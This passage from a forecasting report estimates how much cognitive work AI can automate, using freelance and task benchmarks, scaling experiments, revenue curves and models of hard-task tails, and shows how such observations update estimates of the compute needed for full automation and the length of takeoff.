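Task length doesn't seem to explain why models do worse on the freelance projects than on GDPval's tasks, even though the projects take people four times as long. Within the Remote Labor Index, models do no worse on the projects that took people longest. Current models still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. The best model scored 30% on APEX-Agents, a third test in Brand and Burnham's comparison, although its tasks in banking, consulting and law take experts only about two hours. Those tasks come with many irrelevant files, and their creators deliberately made them hard for AI.

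The kind of output probably matters more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and the results are usually text or Microsoft Office files. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results evaluators can inspect in a web viewer, so it contains a lot of video, product design and architecture. Models are worse at producing and checking this kind of work. In the original evaluation, 46% of the AI submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files.

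Such work can be hard to judge. In one architecture project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety had calibrated on earlier models put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure.

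A whole project also gives an agent more ways to fail. Suppose a project has ten necessary parts and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 11% of the time. A test that scored the parts separately would give the agent 80%, but a client would usually reject its work.

### Which test is closer to "readily perform"

Davidson's test is whether using AI would be profitable after a year of reorganisation. The Remote Labor Index applies the more relevant standard, whether a paying client would accept the work, but GDPval covers a more representative mix of jobs. A low score on 3D animation doesn't show that AI is equally bad at insurance reports, and a firm could reorganise to give models the clean, complete instructions that GDPval supplies. But preparing those instructions would cost money, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that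 models did worse with less context.

Acceptable work isn't always profitable, either. Suppose a client tries Fable 5 on every project and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. If the projects it completes would otherwise have cost the average of $633, a 15.8% success rate saves about $100 in freelancer fees per project attempted. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, so a client who spent the whole allowance would lose money. Most attempts cost less than that, and a client who could tell in advance which projects suit AI would do much better.

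Calculating the automated share also requires weighting projects by value. At launch, the leading agent completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of the available $143,991, or 1.2%. If the projects Fable 5 completes are also worth about half the average, its 15.8% of projects represents roughly 7.5% of the total value. That ratio may not hold for Fable 5, because the launch figure is based on only about six successful projects.

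Neither test covers work that involves managing a team or talking to a client. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that people in these professions would still plan, delegate and check work even if models had near-perfect scores, much as programmers now do with coding agents. Full automation has to include those tasks too.

### Steep or gentle decline with task length

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tests whether AI's success depends on task length across the labour market. The researchers drew 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's occupational database and wrote up to two specific examples of each. They kept only tasks where a language model seemed likely to save at least 10% of a worker's time. People with experience of the work then rated answers from 41 models on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 meant a manager would accept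 the answer without edits, but only as minimally sufficient.

The title contrasts two ways automation could spread. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length. In a rising tide, success improves gradually on tasks of every length. Success falls more steeply with task length in a crashing wave. In this study, a tenfold increase in length lowers the odds of success by about a quarter, so a 60% success rate would fall to 53%. With the equivalent slope from METR's original tasks, which were mostly software work, it would fall to 34%.

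| | Success on a one-hour task | Success on a ten-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Slope in the labour-market study | 60% | 53% |
| Slope on METR's original tasks | 60% | 34% |

Mertens and colleagues considered whether errors in the reported task times had flattened their curve. To explain the difference, those times would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which seems implausible. They think a better explanation is that METR's tasks have fairly definite answers, while theirs are open-ended. Their setup may also contribute. The models received all the information they needed and gave a single answer of up to 700 words, so early mistakes had few chances to spoil later steps.

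Time horizons are misleading for this kind of work because success hardly depends on task length, so a small general improvement lengthens the horizon a lot. The length of task that frontier models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, faster than METR's recent trend. Over those five quarters, success on 1.5-hour tasks rose only from 60% to a little over 70%, and the failure rate takes more than two years to halve. Extrapolating the horizon alone would therefore predict full automation far too early.

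In the study, newer models improved by similar amounts in most fields, which suggests that progress carries over from one kind of work to another. Success rates ranged only from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, counting just the tasks in those jobs that involve text. Computer and mathematical work was below average at 56%, although its tasks were among the longest.

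However, larger models improved mainly on short tasks, while newer models improved about equally on short and long ones. Effective compute treats a bigger training run and a better algorithm as interchangeable. If they help with different kinds of tasks, forecasters who count orders of magnitude of effective compute also need to specify how much comes from each.

### What slope the scores imply

The three sets of scores give very different slopes. The next table assumes that effective compute grew at the working rate of 1.1 OOM a year and that the odds of success rise by a constant factor for each OOM.

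| Test | Change in best score | Increase in odds per OOM | Effective compute from the latest score to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% to 74% in about 4 months | 22x | 0.6 OOM |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 15.8% in about 8 months | 15x | 1.7 OOM |
| Labour-market study, 1.5-hour tasks | 60% to 70% in 15 months | 1.4x | 6.5 OOM |

The GDPval figure compares models from two companies over a very short period, and 95% may be unattainable because some tasks leave little room to improve on the human's work. Better tools explain part of the gain on the Remote Labor Index. In the first evaluations, agents had an hour and little suitable software. They now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises each draft.

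Some of this improvement comes directly from coding ability. The Center for AI Safety now runs the models in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, with an added tool for using graphical software. An agent that writes and debugs scripts well can use them to build a 3D scene or edit a recording.

The labour-market study errs in the other direction, because it gave models no such tools and its newest models date from 2025. The study projects success rates of 88% to 97% on most of its tasks by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace. It treats that pace as an upper bound, since growth in compute may slow. The freelance results since then suggest that agents with tools can improve much faster, at least from a low starting point.

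### Merali's experiments on training compute

Those slopes depend on an assumed growth rate, because none of the three tests varies compute directly. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Yale economist Ali Merali randomly assigned 300 translators to work without AI or with one of 13 models that differed in training compute, and measured how fast they completed 1,800 tasks. Each tenfold increase in training compute made the translators 12.3% faster and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1%. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as others.

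Merali's second experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), involved more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks, such as writing reports, testing hypotheses and making project charts, took about 26 minutes on average. Participants with access to any AI model had base earnings per minute 81% higher than those without. A year of progress in models reduced the time per task by about 8%, and a tenfold increase in training compute reduced it by about 6%.

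Merali splits the yearly gain between compute and algorithms by subtraction:

1. Training compute grew about 6.1x a year, or 0.79 OOM.
2. At 0.061 log points per OOM, that growth accounts for a 4.8% saving each year.
3. The total saving was 8.3%, which leaves 3.5% for better algorithms and everything else that changed over time.

He attributes 56% of the gain to compute and 44% to algorithms, though the rounded figures above give 58% and 42%. At the same slope, the algorithmic part is equivalent to about 0.58 OOM (3.8x) of compute a year, which falls between the older standard estimate of 3x and the newer one of 6x. This is weak support for either estimate. The compute effect isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31), so the data are compatible with no effect. Newer models also tend to use more compute, and the compute regression in this subtraction doesn't control for release date, so the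 compute share may include some of the gain from algorithms.

If this result measured how fast automation rises with compute, full automation would be implausibly far away. An 81% rise in output per minute means a task takes about 55% as long as before, which under Amdahl's law corresponds to an automated share of 45%. Another OOM would raise that share to only about 48%. At that rate, a 20x speed-up would take nearly 40 OOM, or about 29 years at 8% a year. Even the translators' larger gain would imply about 20 OOM from the same starting point.

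Other results from the same experiment show why this reading is wrong. On self-contained tasks, Merali also graded answers that the models wrote alone. Their scores rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best model averaged above 6, compared with 3.5 for people without AI. People using AI scored about 4.35 whichever model they had, because they improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse. Having a person read, edit and submit every answer limits how much a better model can help, and full automation removes that limit.

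The slope for assisted work is therefore a poor guide to how much more compute full automation needs. The grades for the models' own output are more relevant, although they cover only short tasks that need no outside tools. On tasks that do need such tools, AI's effect on earnings was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The participants used a chatbot with limited access to tools, so this finding is weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

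### A rough share for work outside software

Merali also estimates the effect on the US economy, using an earlier finding that AI could affect 19.9% of its tasks. Multiplying that figure by the 70% success rate from the labour-market study suggests that AI could do about 14% of all work. Excluding physical work from the total would raise the percentage, while accounting for the effort of gathering information, checking answers and changing workflows would lower it. The Remote Labor Index suggests that AI could do about 7.5%, by value, of a harder and more visual set of jobs.

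About 10% therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the automated share of cognitive work outside software, with anything from 5% to 25% plausible. This is a judgement, since both calculations combine figures that researchers collected for other purposes.

The central estimate for software and AI research was 40%. The odds at 40% are six times the odds at 10%, so other knowledge work is about 1.2 OOM behind software on the fastest slope Kwa considers plausible, and about 2.2 OOM behind in the middle of his range. At the working rate, that is a delay of one to two years. The delay would be longer if work outside software also gains less from each OOM, as the labour-market study suggests it might.

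### Revenue as an indicator

Revenue covers all the work customers pay AI to do, including work that no test includes. On AI Futures Project's revenue curve, revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To place the Automated Coder on this curve, AI Futures Project has to guess how much the leading company would be earning when the Automated Coder arrives.

An error in that guess matters less than its size suggests. A target ten times too high is 15 points too far away, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so the error delays the forecast by about one year and adds 1.1 OOM to the compute requirement. For example, if the leading company earns $50 billion a year, a target of $500 billion is 15 points away and a target of $5 trillion is 30 points away.

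The same curve gives a crude estimate for full automation. Workers worldwide earn $50 trillion each year, which is 1,000 times the revenue in this example. Revenue would match that total after 45 more points, which would take three years and 3.3 OOM at current rates. But AI companies may earn less than the workers they replace. If competition kept prices at a hundredth of former wages, revenue would be only $500 billion when AI did all the work, and the same curve would put full automation one year away.

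Falling prices can also hide progress in the short run. If the price of a task halves and customers buy twice as many tasks, revenue stays the same while AI does twice the work. The price of a given level of ability has recently fallen much faster than that. Revenue can also rise without any gain in capability, when more firms start using a model that came out last year.

The supply of chips also distorts revenue. A company with too few chips has to turn customers away or raise prices, and it can increase sales by moving chips from research to serving customers. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its curve leaves out this division of compute and changes in profit margins. Partly for these reasons, its forecasters expect revenue growth to slow. Anthropic's revenue has grown about 10x a year for several years, but their median estimate of its current growth is 5x to 7x. At 6x a year, a thousandfold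 increase takes almost four years, compared with three at 10x.

### Adoption

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that close to 53% of the population had adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, a faster spread than that of the personal computer or the internet. But this figure doesn't measure how much of their work users hand over to AI. An accountant who asks a chatbot to reword an email once a month may count as a user while doing all her accounting without AI.

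Estimates of the automated share based on use or revenue are probably too low. If 53% of workers used AI and each gave it a tenth of their work, the observed share would be 5.3%, even if AI could do a tenth of everyone's work. Some workers have good reasons not to use AI, such as confidential records or rules that require a person's signature. Work doesn't count toward the automated share if a firm couldn't remove these obstacles within a year.

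Newly created work shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports joint research with Upwork, which found that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. As in software, work that clients wouldn't otherwise have commissioned doesn't count towards automating the old jobs.

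## Whether the last tasks are much harder

Tests, surveys and revenue figures all cover work that AI can do now or can almost do. Full automation also requires AI to do the hardest tasks, which may have little in common with the easy ones. A model that gets better at entering a bookkeeper's invoices may get no better at helping the owner decide whether the firm can afford another van. If so, a forecaster could measure today's automated share perfectly and still be wrong by many orders of magnitude about the compute needed for full automation.

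### Tasks with and without a ceiling

Korinek and Suh (2024) formalize this argument in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing a slide and reading the expressions on students' faces. They rank the tasks by how much compute a machine needs for each one. At any time, machines can do every task that needs less than some level of compute, I, which grows exponentially. The share of tasks automated at that level, Φ, depends on how compute requirements are distributed across tasks.

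- If the spread is unbounded, the share left to people is I^−λ. Each tenfold increase in I removes the same fraction of the remaining tasks, so some always remain and full automation has no finite requirement.
- If the spread is bounded, Φ = log I ÷ log I_max. Each tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points until I reaches I_max, and then AI can do everything.

Their ranking uses the compute needed to run a task, whereas the full-automation requirement concerns training, but the same two shapes can describe either.

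In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the two cases can have very different timelines. In their unbounded "business-as-usual" scenario, the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% of its current value each year, so it would take about 400 years to fall from 60% to 1%. In their two bounded scenarios, AI does every task within 20 years or within five. The 20-year and five-year timelines are assumptions that Korinek and Suh took from a forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

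A fourth scenario mixes the two shapes. AI automates a large part of the work within a few years, but an unbounded tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse much as in the five-year scenario, then start rising again around year nine, once the economy has built enough capital to make workers scarce. So even mass automation and a wage crash would not prove that full automation was near.

Human brains have finite computing power, so no task that people do can need an unlimited amount of it. This is a good reason to think the compute needed for full automation has a ceiling, but it doesn't establish how high that ceiling is. Korinek and Suh also mention tasks that society may choose to keep for people, such as some of those done by judges and priests. More compute wouldn't lead to the automation of those tasks. New occupations don't necessarily lengthen the tail of hard tasks either, because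 in their framework a new job mostly recombines old tasks. Writing prompts for AI, for example, combines deciding what you want, writing a request and judging the result.

### GATE's straight line

Epoch AI's GATE model, described in *GATE* (2025), uses a bounded curve. The automated share stays at a starting value f₀ until effective compute C reaches a threshold C₀. It then rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, reaching 100% at the requirement T:

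f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) ÷ (log T − log C₀)

By default, f₀ is 10% and T is 10^36.5 effective FLOP, an estimate based on Cotra's report. Users can set T anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41. The largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10.8 OOM below the default T. New automation happens over the last 55% of that distance (5.9 OOM), so it begins at about 4 × 10^30 effective FLOP. Each further OOM adds about 15 percentage points of automation.

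These defaults fit poorly with what AI already does. Nesov's guess for the largest models of 2026 comes to about 2 × 10^28 effective FLOP in early-2025 terms, even if algorithms have improved 6x a year since then. GATE also lets developers substitute inference compute for training compute, but only up to the equivalent of 2.5 orders of magnitude of training. With the full 2.5, today's models would add about 3 percentage points to the starting 10%. Epoch AI based that 10% on the history of computing and automation, not on tests of language models.

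Mismatched units are probably part of the problem. GATE measures algorithmic efficiency relative to the start of 2025, while Cotra stated her requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3x a year, converting her requirement to 2025 algorithms would lower T by about 2.4 OOM. Epoch AI says it has only weak evidence for where automation begins, and that the model would work with any other curve. GATE is useful for working out how a bounded curve would affect the economy, but it offers no independent evidence that the true curve is bounded.

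### Three curves that agree today

The following comparison is this report's own arithmetic. It starts from the middle of Kwa's ranges, with AI able to do 37.5% of AI research and a logistic curve with 1/v = 2.85, so v is 0.351. A power-law tail, which is Korinek and Suh's unbounded case, can match both the share and the slope:

1. The logistic's slope is v × f × (1 − f) × 2.303 per OOM. That is 0.351 × 0.375 × 0.625 × 2.303 = 0.189, or about 19 percentage points.
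2. On the power-law curve, the share left to people is 0.625 × (E ÷ E_today)^−k, and the slope today is k × 0.625 × 2.303. Setting this equal to 0.189 gives k = 0.13.
3. To reach 99% automation, the share left to people has to fall from 62.5% to 1%, a factor of 62.5. The base-10 logarithm of 62.5 is 1.80, and dividing by k (0.1316 before rounding) gives 13.6 OOM.

The logistic reaches 99% after 6.3 OOM more compute. A straight line like GATE's, with the same starting point of 37.5% and the same initial slope of 19 points per OOM, reaches 99% after 3.2 OOM.

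| Effective compute added | Straight line | Logistic | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 1 OOM | 56% | 57% | 54% |
| 2 OOM | 75% | 75% | 66% |
| 3 OOM | 94% | 87% | 75% |
| 4 OOM | 100% | 94% | 81% |
| 6 OOM | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Needed for 99% | 3.2 OOM | 6.3 OOM | 13.6 OOM |

At the working rate, the straight line reaches 99% automation three years after January 2026, the logistic almost six years after, and the power-law tail more than twelve. But after one more OOM, the three curves differ by only about 3 percentage points. The uplift measurements are consistent with anywhere from 20% to 60% automation in mid-2026, so no existing survey or trial could distinguish the curves.

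Kwa's logistic also never reaches full automation at any finite E. Near the top, the share left to people falls in proportion to E^−0.35, so the logistic differs from the power-law curve mainly in how quickly that share falls. 13.6 OOM isn't an upper limit, because a curve could match today's share and slope but flatten more later.

Past data are little help in judging whether the last tasks are much harder. The power-law curve reaches zero about 1.6 OOM below today's models. At the working rate, that implies AI could do no AI research in the summer of 2024, but models were already completing some research-engineering tasks by then. This only shows that the bottom of the curve has a different shape, and the top could still follow a power law.

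### When the last gains in accuracy cost too much

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) gives an economic reason for firms to leave some work to people. AI gets more accurate with more data, training and model size, but each further gain costs more than the last. A firm therefore stops improving its system when the next gain would cost more than the labour it saves. A hospital might have AI sort scans into normal and abnormal, or narrow the possible diagnoses to a few, and leave the rest to a radiologist.

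Li and colleagues studied computer vision using 420 visual tasks from the US Department of Labor's occupational database. In a late 2023 survey, they asked 3,778 people familiar with the work how often workers make mistakes. They used GPT-4o to estimate how many visual decisions each task involves, and five researchers checked the estimates. To estimate costs, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image model in 80 configurations that varied the amount of data, the model's size and the number of categories it had to distinguish.

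When the task was to sort images into two categories, moving from a small training set-up to a medium one raised the share of labour the AI could replace from 80% to 91%. With 500 categories, the share rose from 35% to 75%. The medium set-up used five times as many training steps and 20 times as many parameters, so roughly 100 times the compute. The remaining human labour fell by factors of 2.2 and 2.6. If it follows a power law in compute, the exponents are 0.17 and 0.21, which lie between the 0.13 and 0.35 of the curves above. However, small image classifiers are a poor guide to general-purpose models, and the medium set-up also had four times as much data.

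Li and colleagues estimate that if each firm has to build its own computer vision system, automation is worthwhile for only 10.8% of the pay for work the technology could technically do (8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation). If one system can serve the whole economy, full automation is worthwhile for 95.8% of that pay. They conclude that partial automation will often be the long-run outcome, but the 95.8% estimate is evidence against this, because sharing development costs removes most of the reason to stop short of full automation. General-purpose language models are already closer to the shared case, since one developer sells the same model to everyone, although firms still pay to adapt it to their own records and equipment.

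The study explains why a task might not be worth automating, rather than why AI might be unable to do it. Its method assumes that AI can reach the accuracy a job requires with enough data and compute. Davidson's test excludes jobs that AI could do only at a loss from the automated share, but falling prices can add them without anyone training a more capable model. Cheaper computing doesn't help with jobs that AI can't do at any price.

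### Abilities that may be missing

A more serious objection is that today's AI lacks certain abilities altogether. One is learning on the job. A new bookkeeper learns in her first month which supplier always sends invoices twice, and hundreds of similar things by the end of the year. A language model can consult notes, but its weights normally stay fixed after release, so it doesn't build up skill in the same way. Another is judgement in work where good and bad results are hard to tell apart, because developers then have no reliable score to train on. A third is physical sense, such as knowing how a stuck bolt will behave before you turn it. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, has stressed learning on the job, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has stressed physical sense. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* adds agency and common sense, which remained hard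 for AI even as its reasoning improved.

If AI lacks an ability, a curve fitted to tasks that don't need it can't predict when AI will gain it. Gaining it might require a new method, in which case no amount of compute would be enough for full automation with today's algorithms.

The most detailed argument concerns physical skills. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, starts from the old observation that computers find formal reasoning easy and perception and movement hard. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but took until the 2010s to outline the cats in a photograph as well as people do. Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, explains the difference in several steps:

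1. Recording the strength of every connection in a human brain would take about 100 terabytes, but the human genome holds only about 400 megabytes. Genes therefore can't store what a brain knows, only how to build it and how it learns.
2. A brain performs about 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP by the age of 30. Leading AI models use at least as much compute in training, and far more data.
3. Where people still do better, the brain must therefore have better algorithms.
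4. Evolution has had the most time and reason to improve skills that are old and matter for survival, which above all means perception and movement.

He expects AI to automate software engineering and the abstract parts of research relatively early, and the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons much later. Progress in software since he wrote fits this, though software was already ahead at the time. As a rough test, he suggests that AI should automate a skill sooner if the best people are far better at it than the typical person. Large differences between people suggest that evolution hasn't refined the skill much.

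The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox reflects AI researchers' values more than any fact about tasks, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). The paradox could appear because researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, which leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. This objection weakens the paradox as a general rule, but Erdil's argument about what the brain achieves with limited data doesn't depend on that rule.

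How much this affects the compute requirement depends on the definition of cognitive work. Davidson includes anything the brain does, which arguably covers guiding a surgeon's hands. A forecaster who counts only work that people can do from a computer leaves out much of the tail Erdil describes.

### Why the tail might still be short

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Erdil argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some degree, but badly for tasks it can't do at all. He doesn't conclude that progress will be slow. Past forecasters who assumed that AI would keep its weaknesses were often wrong. In 2013, the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne wrote that computers could perform only tasks for which a programmer could specify the rules in advance. Language models now do many tasks that nobody could write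 rules for. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do didn't include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions about a text.

Erdil also predicted in March 2025 that AI would do very badly on a good test of remote work, and that extrapolating its early scores in a straight line would wrongly suggest that success was decades away. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which appeared later that year, rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months.

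These cases are good evidence against treating any current failure as permanent. They are weaker evidence that the last tasks will be automated quickly, because people mainly remember the supposed limits that AI has passed. The worry about work that is hard to check also remains, but for a different reason. Frey and Osborne thought computers needed clear measures of success because programmers had to write the rules, whereas developers now want such measures because they make reinforcement learning easier.

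Erdil bases another reply on the human brain. He argues that for any cognitive task people do, there must be a learning algorithm smaller than 100 megabytes that can master it with about 10^24 FLOP and a lifetime's data. Developers don't yet have this algorithm. He guesses that finding it would take between the 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP already used on AI in total and 10^45 FLOP, with every OOM equally likely. If total compute grows 1,000-fold by 2030, it will cover 3 of at least 15 OOM, which gives about a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the true chance is significantly higher because developers can use extra compute to make up for a worse algorithm. The range is so wide that it shows little more than that the compute needed has a finite upper limit.

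The best reason to expect a short tail is that many of the remaining tasks may need the same few abilities. If AI could learn on the job, it would become more useful to bookkeepers, engineers and hospital managers at once. Automating the last few subtasks has a similarly broad effect in Davidson's toy model. A long tail is more plausible if every occupation has its own unrelated difficulties.

Gains were similar across fields in the labour-market study, which offers some support for the idea that different tasks draw on shared abilities. But Mertens and colleagues left out tasks where a language model seemed unlikely to save much time, and many of those are probably among the last to be automated.

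For work done entirely on a computer, a tail close to the logistic seems more likely than one as long as the power-law example, because nearly every job uses the abilities that AI most obviously lacks for such work. The longer tail is more plausible for perception and movement. Both judgements rest on thin evidence.

### How to tell a short tail from a long one

The most direct evidence would be how much extra compute it takes to halve the work left to people. The example curves give these figures:

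| Work left to people | Straight line | Logistic | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 62.5% to 31% | 1.7 OOM | 1.6 OOM | 2.3 OOM |
| From 31% to 16% | 0.8 OOM | 1.1 OOM | 2.3 OOM |
| From 16% to 8% | 0.4 OOM | 1.0 OOM | 2.3 OOM |

If the tail is short, the second halving of the work left to people takes much less compute than the first, while on the power-law curve every halving takes the same amount. At the working rate, the work left to people would fall to 16% by about the middle of 2028 on the logistic curve and by early 2030 on the power-law curve. On the power-law curve, people would still be doing about 27% of the work in mid-2028. By Amdahl's law, that is an uplift of 3.6x, compared with 6.4x on the logistic curve. Surveys that repeated the same questions about the same jobs might detect a difference of that size if they excluded work people do only because AI made it cheap.

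Researchers could get some evidence sooner by collecting tasks that today's best models fail, drawn from many occupations, and giving the same tasks to each new model. If failures in unrelated jobs start to disappear together, those jobs probably depended on the same missing ability. If each new model succeeds at a different handful of tasks, there is probably a long tail of separate problems. Researchers would have to choose the tasks before the new models arrive, because otherwise they could too easily pick ones that support either conclusion.

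Researchers could also give each model 100 times the usual budget on the tasks it fails. If the model then succeeds, the obstacle is price, and it could disappear within a few years if prices keep falling at recent rates. If the model still makes the same mistakes, it needs more training or a better method.

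## Updating beliefs about arrival and takeoff together

Tests like these would take years to produce a clear result. In the meantime, forecasters can observe roughly how much effective compute AI had when it first did a given share of the work. That observation bears on their beliefs about both the date of full automation and the length of takeoff.

Suppose AI becomes able to do 20% of cognitive tasks at effective compute S. Then

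log R = log S + G

where R is the full-automation requirement, G is the 20-to-100% gap in OOM, and the logarithms are base 10. Knowing S fixes only the ratio of the requirement to the gap. If S is 10^29 FLOP, the requirement could be 10^30 with a gap of 1 OOM, or 10^38 with a gap of 9. Early partial automation can therefore mean a low requirement, a wide gap, or some of each, and how a forecaster divides the surprise between them depends on what he or she believed before.

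### An illustrative update

As an illustration, suppose a forecaster considers five possible compute requirements, in terms of 2020 algorithms, and gives each a 20% chance. The expected gap for each comes from Davidson's conditional guesses, with the values for 10^32 and 10^34 interpolated. The true gap follows a bell curve around the expected gap, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude.

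AI then reaches 20% at 10^29 FLOP. The update takes three steps:

1. For each requirement, find the gap it now needs. For 10^36, that is 36 − 29 = 7 OOM.
2. Count how many standard deviations, z, separate the needed gap from the expected one. For 10^36, z is (7 − 4) ÷ 1.5 = 2.
3. Multiply the requirement's old weight by e^(−z²/2), which is 0.14 for 10^36, and rescale the five results so that they add up to 100%.

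| Requirement (FLOP) | Expected gap | Gap needed | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 2.5 OOM | 1 OOM | 20% | 25% |
| 10^32 | 3 OOM | 3 OOM | 20% | 41% |
| 10^34 | 3.5 OOM | 5 OOM | 20% | 25% |
| 10^36 | 4 OOM | 7 OOM | 20% | 6% |
| 10^38 | 5.5 OOM | 9 OOM | 20% | 3% |

The mean requirement, averaging the exponents, falls from 10^34 to about 10^32.4. The mean gap falls only from 3.7 to 3.4 OOM.

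The gap changes so little because two effects nearly cancel. AI reached 20% at 1.3 OOM less compute than the forecaster had expected (about 10^30.3). For any particular requirement, reaching 20% earlier means a wider gap. But it also makes low requirements more likely, and Davidson pairs those with narrow gaps. If the expected gap were 3.7 OOM for every requirement, the mean would stay at 3.7.

Observing partial automation also makes the forecaster in this example more certain about the requirement, but not about the gap. The standard deviation of the requirement falls from 2.8 to 1.9 OOM, while that of the gap rises slightly, from 1.8 to 1.9 OOM.

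### How the starting beliefs change the result

That conclusion depends on starting out much surer of the gap than of the requirement. Davidson was less sure of the gap than that, since he wouldn't have been surprised by one of 8 OOM, nearly three standard deviations above his best guess of 4 in the example. Doubling the standard deviation to 3 OOM fits his stated uncertainty better. The requirement then falls only to 10^33.4, and the gap widens to 4.4 OOM. A forecaster already certain that the requirement was 10^34 would have to attribute the whole surprise to the gap and conclude that it was 5 OOM.

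| Case | Mean requirement, before and after | Mean gap, before and after | Time to full automation at 1.1 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 10^34, 10^32.4 | 3.7, 3.4 OOM | 3.1 years |
| AI can do 5%, not 20%, at 10^29 | 10^34, 10^33.7 | 3.7, 3.7 OOM | 4.3 years |
| High requirements likelier at the start | 10^35.6, 10^33.5 | 4.3, 4.5 OOM | 4.1 years |
| Gap twice as uncertain | 10^34, 10^33.4 | 3.7, 4.4 OOM | 4.0 years |
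| AI reaches 20% at 10^31 | 10^34, 10^35.2 | 3.7, 4.2 OOM | 3.8 years |
| Every expected gap 2 OOM wider | 10^34, 10^35.0 | 5.7, 6.0 OOM | 5.5 years |

The second case matters because AI may not have reached 20% yet. The evidence from paid work put the share outside software at about 10%, between the 5% and 20% used here. If AI can do 5% of tasks at 10^29 FLOP, then on Davidson's curve it reaches 20% about 1 OOM later, at 10^30. The mean requirement ends up 1.3 OOM higher than in the example. Full automation comes 1.2 years later, but takeoff is only 0.3 years longer, since most of the extra wait comes before takeoff starts. (A requirement of 10^30 would then need a gap of zero, which is hard to believe, so the 9% weight it keeps is generous.)

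In the third case, the forecaster gives the five requirements starting weights of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35%. The same observation lowers the mean requirement by 2.1 OOM, more than in the example, and slightly widens the gap. This forecaster should now expect full automation sooner but a slightly longer takeoff.

Observing 20% automation can also raise the estimated requirement for full automation. Nesov's guess for the largest models of 2026 comes to between 10^30 and 6 × 10^31 effective FLOP in 2020 terms, depending on how fast algorithms have improved, so 10^31 may be closer to the truth than 10^29. If AI reaches 20% automation only at 10^31, full automation can't require just 10^30, and higher requirements become more likely. The estimated requirement is then almost 3 OOM higher than in the example, but the wait is only eight months longer. As in the 2025 revision, an error in converting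 to 2020 algorithms has little effect on the estimated date.

The last row assumes the final tasks are harder than Davidson thought. A forecaster who expects a long tail, and adds 2 OOM to every expected gap to account for it, had expected AI to reach 20% at about 10^28.3. Reaching 20% at 10^29 is later than this forecaster expected, so their estimate of the compute needed for full automation goes up. Two people can therefore see the same automation and reasonably revise their estimates in opposite directions. Changing the expected gap also shifts the date more than any other change in the table, but the observation provides less evidence about the gap than about the other beliefs.

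### From gaps to years

Before AI reaches 20% automation, the time until full automation is the time to reach 20% plus the takeoff from 20% to 100%. The same news can shorten our estimate of the time to 20% and lengthen our estimate of the takeoff. Once AI is at 20%, the time left until full automation is just the length of the takeoff, so anyone who then expects full automation within two years also expects a takeoff of less than two years.

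| Gap | Weight in the example | At 0.7 OOM a year | At 1.1 OOM a year | At 2 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 25% | 1.4 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| 3 OOM | 41% | 4.3 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 5 OOM | 25% | 7.1 years | 4.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 7 OOM | 6% | 10 years | 6.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 9 OOM | 3% | 12.9 years | 8.2 years | 4.5 years |

The outer columns roughly match the range Davidson had in mind for this period. He thought effective compute would probably grow by more than 5x a year between 20% and 100% automation, and could grow by 100x.

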